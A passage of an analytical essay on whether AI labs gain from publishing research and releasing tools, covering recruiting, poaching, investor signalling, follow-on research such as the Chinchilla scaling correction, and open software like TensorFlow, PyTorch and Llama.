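In a longer version of the model, scientists also care about citations, which can only come from other scientists who publish. As more labs stop publishing, papers from the remaining open labs will get fewer citations from the people whose opinions their authors value most. The freedom to publish then does less to attract scientists to any lab, which may help secrecy spread. But Gans and colleagues deliberately leave out one of the main arguments for publishing, that it helps a firm absorb outside science, so the firms in their model have less reason to publish than real ones.

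### Openness as a recruiting tool in AI

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, privately gave recruitment as a reason for the lab to share its research. On 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's public launch, he wrote to Elon Musk, who was then helping to fund it. Sutskever thought that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use what it had shared. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes" (full text on Internal Tech Emails). OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a post about its dispute with Musk, but the quotation in the body of the post ends just before this clause.

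Sutskever was writing privately to someone who already backed the project, not to potential recruits, so he probably meant more or less what he said. He described a temporary measure for a lab with few other attractions. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in funding, but as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. A lab in that position can't outbid Google on pay, and it loses little by letting people publish while it has no product to protect.

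Apple had plenty of money, but it had banned its AI researchers from publishing. Fortune (2016) reported that the ban hurt its ability to attract top talent and made people doubt whether it was at the cutting edge. In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research, told a conference in Barcelona that Apple would start to publish. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that Apple did this to attract and retain researchers. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, had made the same criticism of Apple a month earlier, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*, but he was competing with Apple for the same people. Apple's own decision is better evidence, because such a secretive company is unlikely to have relaxed its policy unless hiring had become difficult. None of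 these reports gives figures on whether Apple's hiring then improved.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, goes further and argues that the company loses nothing by publishing papers and opening its code. In remarks that the University of Technology Sydney published in English (UTS, 2025), he said that closed labs will have only a short-lived advantage and that DeepSeek's value lies in its team and the know-how they build up. Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China* quotes him calling open source "more of a cultural act than a commercial one" and an additional honour that helps attract people to the company. He also said that engineers take satisfaction in being followed.

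Liang was speaking in public and had good reason to make openness sound attractive. His argument also has a weak point, because if the value is in the team, a competitor can try to hire the team.

### Google DeepMind since 2023

Google DeepMind is the nearest thing to a test of how restricting publication affects an open lab's recruiting. It built its reputation on published breakthroughs such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but later tightened its publication rules and began delaying some sensitive papers for six months. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.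 In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publishing rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The first and last figures in the comparison may be unreliable. Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted those transfers as arrivals, the early figure of 12 is too high. Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, before the last quarter ended and in a month when several famous people left.

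Ratios of hires to departures also depend heavily on growth. A lab that doubles in size every year hires many people for each one it loses, even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. If a lab grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *q* of its staff leave, it makes (*g* + *q*)/*q* hires for each departure. The last column of the table uses Zeki's growth rates and assumes that 10% of staff leave each lab every year.

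| Lab | Hires per departure, as Zeki measured them | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure if 10% left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 3.7 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 10.7 |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16.2 |

The comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the measured ratios come from shorter periods. Still, if researchers at all three labs were equally likely to leave, the labs would rank in the same order, with large gaps between them. Much of the gap between DeepMind and Anthropic comes from Anthropic being young and growing fast. Fast growth may be a sign that people want to work there, but it also depends on having the money to pay them.

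The DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed, three current and two former, gave other reasons for the departures. Meta and Microsoft were offering large amounts of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer pre-IPO shares, which may multiply in value. Morale was sinking, and people were frustrated at Google's place in the AI race. DeepMind had also reorganised itself around its commercial model, Gemini. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". That complaint is about the choice of work, which, as we saw in Stern's survey, is hard to separate from the freedom to publish.

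The leavers' destinations also count against the publishing explanation. Of those who left in the past twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who resigned mainly because of restrictions on publishing would be unlikely to choose OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither publishes how it trains its best models. Anthropic does publish a good deal of safety research, and that may be enough for many recruits. If so, a lab can get much of the recruiting benefit by publishing papers that give competitors little help, as we would expect a sensible firm to do. Meta, for years the most open of the large American labs, had a ratio of only 3. Mistral, which releases many of its models' weights, is a partial exception, because it and Anthropic both gained from DeepMind's shrinking share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

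DeepMind's gains and losses by field are some evidence for Zeki's reading. The embargo covered generative AI, and DeepMind lost ground in language models, the speciality of 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. It gained in robotics and in machine learning for science, where its papers are less commercially sensitive. We would expect roughly this pattern if the rules were driving people away, but it would probably have appeared without any change in the rules, because rivals will pay most for language-model specialists and DeepMind was deliberately expanding in robotics and science.

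DeepMind probably lost some researchers because it restricted publishing, especially long-serving ones who had joined to do open-ended science. The effect looks small compared with that of pay, shares and the sense of being on the winning side. Someone who would take 20% less pay to be able to publish might still accept an offer of several times the salary. If publishing shrinks a lab's lead, it can also make the lab less attractive to recruits who are paid partly in shares, because shares are worth most at the lab that people expect to win.

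### Author lists and poaching

Publishing also advertises a lab's staff to rivals, who can see the names on a paper and judge the work. When a company keeps its research secret, outsiders can't easily tell who had the ideas, so the company knows more about its researchers' worth than anyone who might try to hire them. Sauermann and Roach found that some scientists publish partly to move to better-paid jobs. They warn that people who accept less money for this reason may later demand more or leave, in which case the employer's 20% saving would be temporary.

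AI labs have lost researchers after publishing well-known papers. According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 people named on the paper for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, have left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic in summer 2026, and two of his co-authors followed. The researchers who wrote the transformer paper also left Google in the years after it appeared. But losing 13 of 29 people over about five years is roughly 11% a year, which is not obviously more than a technology company should expect among people this sought after. DeepMind had also moved most of the AlphaFold authors to other projects, which may have unsettled them more than offers from recruiters did.

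Secrecy would only partly protect a lab from poaching, because competitors can identify its researchers from public information. Zeki used only public information to compile its records of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. A paper adds evidence of who is good, which matters most for junior researchers without a reputation. When a rival does poach a researcher, the lab's lead shrinks because the lab slows down a little and the rival speeds up.

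### Publishing to convince investors

A company doing difficult research knows far more about its prospects than its investors do. Press releases are promotional, and early earnings mean little in a business such as biotechnology, where a firm loses money until it sells its first product. A paper is more credible because independent scientists have checked it. David Wehrheim, an economist at IESE Business School, calls a paper "essentially an audited document".

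IESE Insight's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* describes how Stefano Baruffaldi, Markus Simeth and a colleague tested whether companies publish research to attract investors' attention. Between 2000 and 2010, some brokerage houses merged or closed, and companies their analysts had followed lost some of their coverage through no action of their own. These companies responded by publishing more scientific papers, while their earnings forecasts and patent filings did not rise significantly. The papers led more people to search Google for the companies' share symbols and look the companies up on Bloomberg, the financial data service, and newspapers covered them more.

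This is good evidence that firms publish partly to inform investors, and that investors notice. It is stronger than most evidence in the field because the closures were an outside shock. It doesn't show how much money the papers brought in, or whether the research went faster as a result. Competitors could also read the papers. The IESE article illustrates this risk with Google, whose head of AI told staff in 2023 that OpenAI had been reading and using its research.

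The result only partly applies to AI. The companies in the study were publicly traded and relied on analysts to explain them. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in the summer of 2026, and a large private investor can ask for a demonstration or look at the accounts in confidence. Sales are also a more direct sign of success than a journal's approval. To attract investors, a lab needs to publish only its results, which help rivals less than its methods do. Benchmark scores and a working product will often be enough.

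Papers probably matter more to investors when a lab has nothing to sell yet. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Nolan reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver's published record must have helped, but DeepMind had paid for that research and the investment went to a new competitor.

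OpenAI realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. Musk thought in December 2018 that even several hundred million would be too little. OpenAI was then fairly open by today's standards, but its openness had not brought in anything close to these sums, and OpenAI said it needed a for-profit company to raise them. Donors may be content to see research given away, but investors want a return and may well prefer a lab to keep its most valuable methods secret. Openness does not rule out raising capital, however. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes from 2026 in which Liang explained to investors how a lab that gives away its weights can make money.

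### Recruiting when AI systems do more of the research

Closed labs can now attract researchers with tools that an open lab would find hard to match. Frazier and Chandar (2026) note in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that researchers inside the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can get. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. An ambitious scientist might well prefer having those tools to publishing more papers.

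We can only infer how this affects the value of recruiting. If agents do most of the work, a lab needs fewer people for each unit of progress, and computing power should matter more. But each researcher also directs several times as much work, so their choice of problems matters more. The second effect seems at least as strong for now, since labs are still paying very large sums for a small number of people. Publishing may therefore continue to help attract the best recruits even as it stops mattering for the rest.

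If AI systems eventually choose the problems as well, the recruiting argument for openness largely disappears. In Gans and colleagues' account, a firm accepts the risk of disclosure because its scientists gain recognition from their papers, and a lab doesn't have to offer credit to its own software. The risk would remain and probably grow, because a rival's agents could read and test a new method within days.

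## Does outside work on a lab's papers come back to help it?

A paper can also help the lab that publishes it by prompting outsiders to do follow-on research that the lab can use. They may improve a method, find a new use for it, or correct a mistake, which can stop the lab from spending more money on it. Their interest may also help the lab's managers choose which projects to fund, because managers often can't judge specialist research but can see whether other specialists take it up.

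### From IBM's superconductors to Lucent's batteries

In 1986, IBM researchers Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electric current without resistance at temperatures that are high for superconductors but still far below freezing. Scientists around the world reproduced the work and improved on it. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Shvadron (2025) counted 6,166 papers by outsiders that cited the discovery, and roughly 445,000 further citations to those papers or to papers citing them. Sixteen IBM patents cite the original paper, and another 563 cite the outside work that followed. By the estimates Shvadron uses, the sixteen were worth $146 million to IBM and the 563 were worth $1.9 billion.

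We can't credit outsiders with the whole $1.9 billion. With so many papers to choose from, a company that files as many patents as IBM would have cited some of them anyway, and a cited paper may have contributed little to the patent. IBM might also have made some of the same advances itself, though probably more slowly.

Universal Display, which develops organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs) for screens, also benefited from outside work on its papers, though on a smaller scale. It published several papers on OLEDs between 2000 and 2002. Researchers in Hong Kong built on them and reported in 2005 that silver worked well as one of the electrodes. In 2007 Universal Display applied for a patent on using a thin layer of silver, or of certain other metals, to make the colours more saturated.

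A lab may also have to pay to use outside work that builds on its papers. In 1997 the founder of a small drug company, now called Sarepta, described a type of molecule that binds to genetic material. Researchers at the University of Western Australia worked out how to use such molecules against Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and patented their methods. Sarepta took a licence to those patents in 2013, and in 2016 it won the first US approval of a drug for the disease.

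Outside work on a lab's papers sometimes doesn't help the lab at all. In 2004 researchers at Bell Labs, then part of Lucent, published a way of controlling how liquids behave on a finely textured surface. Lucent wanted it for batteries, but many outsiders wanted it for other things, such as miniature laboratories on a chip. More than 2,400 patents cite the papers that followed, and none of those patents belongs to Bell Labs or Lucent. A firm benefits from follow-on research only if it has a use for the results. AI labs should benefit more than Lucent did, since a company that sells a general-purpose model can use most improvements in how to train or run one.

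Shvadron finds that companies' own patents directly cite only 7% of the papers the companies published between 1980 and 2000. The patents also cite outside research that built on another 33%. That second figure may overstate how much comes back, because Shvadron counts a link even if it runs through three outside papers, each citing the one before. About four in ten of the indirect links are that long. Counted this way, the average corporate paper in Shvadron's main sample has nearly 13,000 follow-on papers, so a company could easily cite one of them by coincidence.

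### A test using famous neighbours

Counting citations can't show that follow-on research helped the firm. A promising discovery will attract outside scientists and also persuade the firm to spend more on it, so outside research and the firm's spending would rise together even if the outsiders contributed nothing. Shvadron therefore used the way journals once put their issues together, which brought some papers more outside attention without making them better.

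Until the early 2000s, researchers mostly read journals on paper, leafing through whole issues in a library. Journals usually filled issues in the order they had accepted papers, so it was largely luck whether a company's paper appeared alongside one by a famous scientist. The famous name drew readers to the issue, and some of them noticed the company's paper and later built on it. If company papers published alongside a famous scientist's go on to help their firms more than other company papers do, the extra attention is the likely reason, because a stranger's paper in the same issue has no other obvious way of affecting the firm.

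Shvadron measured fame by the h-index. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. For each issue, Shvadron combined the h-indexes of the two most prominent authors, leaving out anyone who wrote the company's own paper. Papers were compared only with others from the same journal and year, controlling for differences between firms and for the prominence of the company's own authors. The sample leaves out conference proceedings. It also leaves out special issues, because editors choose what goes into them. The remaining 164,516 observations come from 1,522 American listed companies between 1990 and 2012.

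The method passed some sensible checks. Famous authors in randomly chosen issues did not predict how much follow-on research a paper received, and the effect of famous authors in the paper's own issue was stronger before reading moved online. The table gives the estimated effect of doubling the follow-on research from outside the firm. The last three rows are calculated from Shvadron's coefficients.

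| Outcome | Average paper | With twice the follow-on research |
|---|---|---|
| The authors publish another paper for the firm | 50% | 59% |
| The authors apply for a patent for the firm at least five years later | 30% | 37% |
| An author still publishes at the firm ten years later | 25% | 33% |
| The authors write another paper with academics | 44% | 53% |
| The firm hires a prominent scientist working on related topics | 8% | 12% |

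The estimated effect was smaller for patents filed at least three years after the paper, and it could have been due to chance. Outside research seems to take a long time to turn into inventions.

On average, scientists whose work attracted more follow-on research were more likely to stay at the firm, which bears on the worry that publishing helps competitors poach researchers. Shvadron suggests that outside work on their topic made them more productive, and that their employer learned from it how good they were. But Shvadron counted people as staying only if they were still publishing at the firm a decade later, so some of the increase may come from people who would have stayed anyway and published for longer.

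These effects are probably too large to apply to AI labs. In the main estimate, doubling a paper's follow-on research raises the chance of another publication by eight or nine percentage points. In a simple comparison of papers that received more and less follow-on research, ignoring their famous neighbours, a doubling goes with a rise of only about half a point. Shvadron argues that the simple comparison understates the benefit, partly because outsiders may avoid topics on which a firm is already active. Another reason is that readers who come across a paper by chance may work in distant fields and find uses that specialists would miss. That is plausible, but an AI lab's important papers reach nearly everyone in the field within days, so publishing brings it few such readers. Doubling a paper's follow-on research is also a big extrapolation, since doubling the combined score of its famous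 neighbours increased it by only about 7%.

Shvadron also tried to separate the use of outside findings from their value as a signal to managers. Doubling the follow-on research raised the chance of a later patent that cited that research from about 4% to 8%. It also raised the chance of a later patent that did not cite it, from 30% to 36%. The inventors of those patents apparently didn't need the outside findings, so Shvadron infers that outside interest had persuaded managers to keep backing the work. This effect looked stronger for less prominent authors, whose managers presumably knew less about how good their research was. Shvadron quotes a former Google Brain employee who wrote that Google for some time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work.

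The benefits were greater when the firm had patented the same invention, when it had done the research without a university partner, and when few others were yet working on the topic. AI labs do most of their research themselves, but they rarely have strong patents, and many others work on their main topics.

### What the study can't tell an AI lab

Shvadron compared published papers with one another, so the study shows that a firm gains when outsiders take more interest in something it has already published, but not whether the firm would have done better to keep the work secret. It also doesn't measure what competitors learned. Shvadron found some indirect evidence that competitors' learning hurts the publishing firm in yearly figures for whole companies. Firms tended to produce fewer patents after other organisations had filed more patents based on follow-on research, though this is only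 a correlation.

Timing is a bigger problem for AI. On average, a company's patents that directly cited its own paper came 3.5 years after publication. Patents that cited follow-on research came 8.2 years after the original paper if the outside work cited that paper directly, and 11.2 or 13.4 years after if the link was longer. Open-weight models take about three to six months to catch up with the best proprietary ones. With delays that long, a lab with a six-month lead may lose it well before any outside improvements arrive. The delay in AI is probably a good deal shorter, though, because AI researchers build on each other's work much faster than chemists did in 1995, and a lab can use an improvement long before anyone files a patent.

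### AI papers and the patents that followed

Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, studied 5,835 papers that 86 listed companies published in leading AI conferences and journals between 2006 and 2016. For each paper, they collected the later papers in the same conferences and journals that cited it, then looked for patents that cited any of those later papers. They wanted to know whether the company or everyone else benefited more as the number of citing papers grew.

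Each additional citing paper was associated with a 2.3% rise in the publishing company's rate of patenting, compared with 0.7% for outsiders. The company's advantage was larger when the citing papers stayed close to its original topic. When other companies, rather than universities, wrote more of the citing papers, both the publishing company and outsiders patented more, and neither had a clear advantage.

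The publishing companies' larger percentage gain starts from a much lower base. Jee and Sohn counted 146 patent applications by the publishing companies and 5,533 by outsiders. A rise of 2.3% on 146 is about three patents, while 0.7% on 5,533 is about 38, so outsiders gained more than ten times as many. But outsiders are a large and mixed group, and if enough of them share the 38 patents, no single one gains as much as the publisher. The effect on the publisher's lead depends on how many went to its closest competitor, which Jee and Sohn do not report. Patents are also a crude measure in AI, where a company may prefer to keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

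Shen's *Spread the Seed to Win a Long Harvest* (2022), as summarised by Shvadron, comes a little closer to comparing publishing with silence. It compared corporate AI patents that had an accompanying scientific paper with AI patents that had none. The results suggest that the papers brought the inventions to a wider range of outside inventors. But patents are public too, so the study compared more disclosure with less. More inventions by outsiders also don't necessarily mean that the company gained.

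*How to grow new applications out of old research* (2026) reports that when deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned out to have far more uses than people had thought, companies invested much more in building on their own earlier research on it. They also made the later work public so that people in other industries would develop applications, and they learned from the results. As with Bell and the transistor, a company can do this fairly safely if the outsiders work in other industries.

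### Programming contests with open and closed phases

All these studies rely on papers that companies decided to publish, but in some programming contests the organisers decide when everyone's work becomes public, and they have changed the rules over the years. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined 19 such contests with 45,914 entries. The problems were NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly, so contestants competed to find better and better answers. A computer scored each entry.

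In the earlier contests, everyone could see and build on the best solutions so far. Later contests hid solutions for the first two days. Yin and Wang compared those two days with the same period in the fully open contests, and with the open phase of the same contest. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records.

Since the contestants didn't choose what to reveal, this is better evidence than most. But the figure includes records set by anyone, so it measures the speed of the whole field and doesn't show whether the person whose solution became public went on to do better. It also counts tiny and large improvements equally, and contestants can make plenty of tiny ones by copying a program and adjusting one part of it. That takes minutes and costs almost nothing, while improving a frontier AI model may take a great many chips.

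Yin and Wang explain the result with a model in which each attempt either starts afresh or changes one part of the best solution so far. If that solution stays hidden, only the record holder can keep improving it, and everyone else must start afresh. In the model, the holder's chance of setting a new record at the *n*th attempt falls roughly as 1/ln *n*, and everyone else's falls as 1/*n*. Between the thousandth attempt and the ten-thousandth, the holder's chance falls by a quarter and the others' by nine tenths.

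Yin and Wang found a similar pattern in closed data-science competitions. Record holders went on setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell steeply. Some of this gap may exist because record holders are better at the task. Still, it suggests that a leader who publishes gives up an advantage that would have grown with time. In return, the leader can build on other people's refinements. That trade could easily be bad for a leader who cares mainly about winning, but it is probably good for one who wants a good solution soon.

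### OpenAI's scaling laws and DeepMind's correction

In January 2020 OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), which a competitor later corrected. A lab training a language model must divide its computing power between making the model larger and training it on more text, because the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The paper measured how a model's errors fall as each number grows, and estimated the best division. It recommended very large models and relatively little data.

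According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their rule was that model size should grow as *C*^0.73 and training data as *C*^0.27, where *C* is computing power. A lab with ten times the computing power should then make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The survey credits this rule with leading to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of the big models that followed were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text whatever their size, according to *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026).

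DeepMind published its correction in March 2022 as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Its researchers had trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a lab with ten times the computing power should increase each about 3.2 times. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with about the same computing power.

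| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | about 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | about 300 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and Nvidia.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains where the ratio of 20 comes from. DeepMind described the model's error, or loss, with a formula of this kind, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

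*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the part of the error that no amount of training removes. The exponents α and β are nearly equal. If we treat them as equal and hold *N* × *D* fixed, the loss is lowest when *D*/*N* = (*B*/*A*)^(1/α). With α at about 0.35 and *B* at about 2.85 times *A*, this comes to 20 tokens per parameter. On the same figures, a lab using Gopher's ratio would need about twice as much computing power as one using the best ratio to reach the same loss.

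The correction was worth up to a doubling of computing power, and OpenAI got it free. This is the clearest case in AI of a lab publishing a result and getting something valuable back. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which must have mattered to OpenAI when it released ChatGPT eight months later and gained millions of users. We can't tell how much OpenAI used the correction, because it has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4. OpenAI might also have found the mistake itself.

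DeepMind's paper did not clearly help OpenAI keep its lead, because DeepMind knew the result first and every other lab could read the paper on the same day as OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, had also left to help found Anthropic, and they already knew how the work was done. The mistake in the 2020 paper may have helped OpenAI for a while, since competitors who followed the paper's advice, as DeepMind seems to have done with Gopher, used a great deal of computing power inefficiently. But OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-3.

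DeepMind in turn gained from its readers' research. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other researchers confirmed that data and model size should grow together, and that later work found the best ratio of data to model size to be lower when the training text is better. A lab that knows this can avoid gathering text it doesn't need.

The correction took 26 months, far less than the eight years or more in Shvadron's sample but much longer than most leads in AI last. It also came from another frontier lab, whereas most of the follow-on research that Shvadron counted came from universities and public research institutes, which publish as a matter of course. Few universities could have afforded to train 400 language models. Other frontier labs are the outsiders best able to find a mistake in a frontier lab's training methods, and they can choose whether to announce it. Now that DeepMind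 delays some of its papers, a lab that made the same mistake might wait longer to hear about it, if it heard at all.

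## Does a lab gain when others build on its tools and models?

Outsiders can't build much on a paper until someone turns it into a working program, which may take months. If a lab releases the program, or the weights of a finished model, outsiders can start using it the same day. People who depend on a tool also have their own reasons to repair and improve it.

Suppose a lab releases the software it uses to train its models. Outside users find faults and add features for free. Students learn the software at university, so the lab's recruits arrive knowing it. Chipmakers and other software developers adapt their products to it, so the lab can buy those products without rewriting its own code. The release may also help the lab sell something else. Economists call products that people use together, like printers and ink, complements, and a firm that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper.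 For example, a company that rents out computers will rent out more of them if the AI software that runs on them is free.

The lab gets most of these benefits only if outsiders adopt its version. If it publishes only a description, they will write their own.

### Google's papers and Hadoop

In 2003 and 2004 Google published papers describing two systems it had built to process copies of the web, but it did not release the code. The Google File System stored very large files across many cheap machines, and MapReduce divided a calculation among them. To count how often each word appears on the web, for instance, thousands of machines each count the words on some of the pages, and other machines then add up the counts for each word. The programmer writes only those two steps, and MapReduce distributes the work and handles machine failures.

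Hadoop, a free system based on the two papers, started in 2006 as a spin-off from an open-source web crawler, according to USENIX (2018). Yahoo, Google's rival in search, paid for much of its development. Google's paper on its database Bigtable led directly or indirectly to three widely used open-source databases, according to Google Cloud's *Bigtable paper earns the SIGOPS 2016 Hall of Fame Award* (2016).

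These outside versions did not work with Google's own. The Next Platform (2016) argued that publishing only papers had backfired with MapReduce, because the industry had settled on Hadoop and Google's system was now the nonstandard one. This mattered once Google wanted to sell cloud computing. Amazon began renting out Hadoop as a service in 2009, about six years before Google did. When Google offered Bigtable to customers in 2015, it made the service compatible with programs written for HBase, an outside copy of Bigtable.

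Hadoop probably didn't slow Google's own engineering. Google already had a working system and soon moved on to newer ones. It was on its third approach to big data by the time of Computer Weekly's *Executive interview* with one of its product managers. But it missed out on recruits who knew its system and a ready market for its cloud. Keeping the code private may still have been the right decision in 2004, when Google had no cloud business and competed with Yahoo in search.

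### Kubernetes and TensorFlow

In 2014 Google released Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines. It used lessons from Borg, the system that ran nearly all of Google's own work. High Scalability's *Paper*, a post about Borg, pointed out that Google released Kubernetes well before it published the Borg paper, whereas ten years earlier outsiders had copied Google's ideas.

This time outsiders adopted Google's version. According to Google's open-source blog, Kubernetes created a large market at comparatively low cost, and users and vendors wrote tools for it that probably attracted more users. Running software on Kubernetes also makes it easier for a customer to leave Amazon, which was well ahead of Google in cloud computing. But Amazon and Microsoft soon sold Kubernetes services too, so Google had to share the market, though it knew the standard well.

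Google released TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks, in November 2015. Jeff Dean, who led much of the work, said he hoped outsiders would help improve it, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). Others suspected that Google mainly wanted to attract recruits.

In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) used the release to study what happens to companies when a scarce skill becomes easier to learn. He counted the AI skills that employees of listed American companies reported on LinkedIn, then compared the market value of companies with more and fewer such skills before and after the release. After the release, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with about $11 million more in market value. Using a second method, which built a closer comparison group for each company, he estimated a gain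 of about $1.6 billion for a company with any AI staff and $14 billion for one of the 60 that used deep learning.

Rock found no matching rise in productivity. He concludes that investors expected AI staff to become more plentiful and cheaper, which made projects that needed them worth more. The estimate depends heavily on the companies with the most AI skills. Without the top fifth, it falls to about $3 million for each 1% and could plausibly be due to chance. Rock also accepts that some other event in late 2015 may have caused the change.

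He left Google out of the analysis, so we don't know what TensorFlow did for Google. Google had one of the largest AI staffs in the world and should have benefited from a bigger supply of trained people, but so should Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. The study is good evidence that releasing a tool creates large spillovers, but it gives no reason to think that Google's lead grew.

Google did not keep the standard either. Facebook, now Meta, released a competing program, PyTorch, in 2017. TensorFlow originally made programmers lay out a whole network before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to find, while PyTorch ran line by line like ordinary Python code. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) attribute PyTorch's victory to its ease of use and the strength of the tools around it. When they wrote, almost 70% of machine-learning papers that came with code used PyTorch. Google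 now contributes to PyTorch, almost entirely to make it run well on Google's own chips. As with Hadoop, Google is fitting its products to someone else's standard, although this time it had released its own code.

### What changed when Meta gave up PyTorch

Yue and Nagle also counted who did the work on both programs. The table covers commits (saved batches of code changes) from April 2020 to September 2023 by the 25 companies with the most contributors. The totals and percentages are calculated from their figures.

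| | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Commits by the company that created it | 52,851 (Meta) | 83,478 (Google) |
| Commits by the other 24 companies | 14,721 | 7,667 |
| Creator's share | 78% | 92% |

Other companies made about 28 commits for every 100 that Meta made, and 9 for every 100 that Google made. Commits vary widely in importance, so these figures are only a rough guide to value. Still, a company that releases a tool should expect to keep doing most of the work on it.

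In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as members of the new foundation's board alongside Meta. Anyone could already use and modify the code, so the handover changed only who decided PyTorch's future. It is therefore a useful test of whether outsiders hesitate to build on a tool that one firm controls.

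A chip maker that spends a year adapting PyTorch to its chips could lose that investment if Meta stopped supporting those chips. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that only uses PyTorch in its products faces much less risk, because it can keep using the code whatever Meta decides.

Yue and Nagle found the pattern this predicts. On their estimates, the chance that a contributor from an outside company made a commit in a given month rose from 11.2% to 15.0% after the handover, an increase of about 35%. They report about 25% because they divided the increase by the later level instead of the earlier one. Among chip makers the chance doubled, from 9.9% to 20.2%, while among other companies it fell slightly. Only the rise among chip makers is clearly larger than chance would produce. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the handover, which might have drawn chip makers to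 AI software anyway, but their work on TensorFlow showed no similar rise.

Meta's participation rose before the handover and then fell sharply, so total activity barely changed. Yue and Nagle conclude that giving up control moves the incentive to invest from one firm to others and may not increase the total. Meta may still have benefited, because it spends heavily on chips and can choose from more suppliers when more kinds of chip run PyTorch well. Nvidia, the supplier with the most to lose from that, was the only large chip maker that contributed less after the change, though Yue and Nagle think this was because it already had enough influence over PyTorch.

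The outside support has lasted. The PyTorch Foundation credits Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as Meta, with providing the engineering and hardware it needs to test the software. Meta's competitors in social media have contributed much less. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, made eight commits in three and a half years, though it can use everything the others wrote.

### Llama

Meta released the first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights publicly within about a week. Outsiders quickly made it cheaper to use. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which ran the model on a laptop by storing each weight less precisely. Researchers at Stanford trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. Other groups adapted Llama to particular subjects. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reports that two of the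 resulting models, MathCoder and WizardCoder, came close to or slightly beat GPT-4 on one test each, in mathematics and programming.

Habibi also tried to measure how much the release stimulated research. He compared activity on GitHub, where programmers share code, between about 6,400 language-model researchers outside Meta and 4,800 people who worked on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% after the release, depending on the method. He is cautious about crediting the release, because their activity was already rising and early 2023 was an exceptionally busy time for AI. These figures also include private work, and when he counted only public code changes, he found a clear increase among academics but not among researchers in industry.

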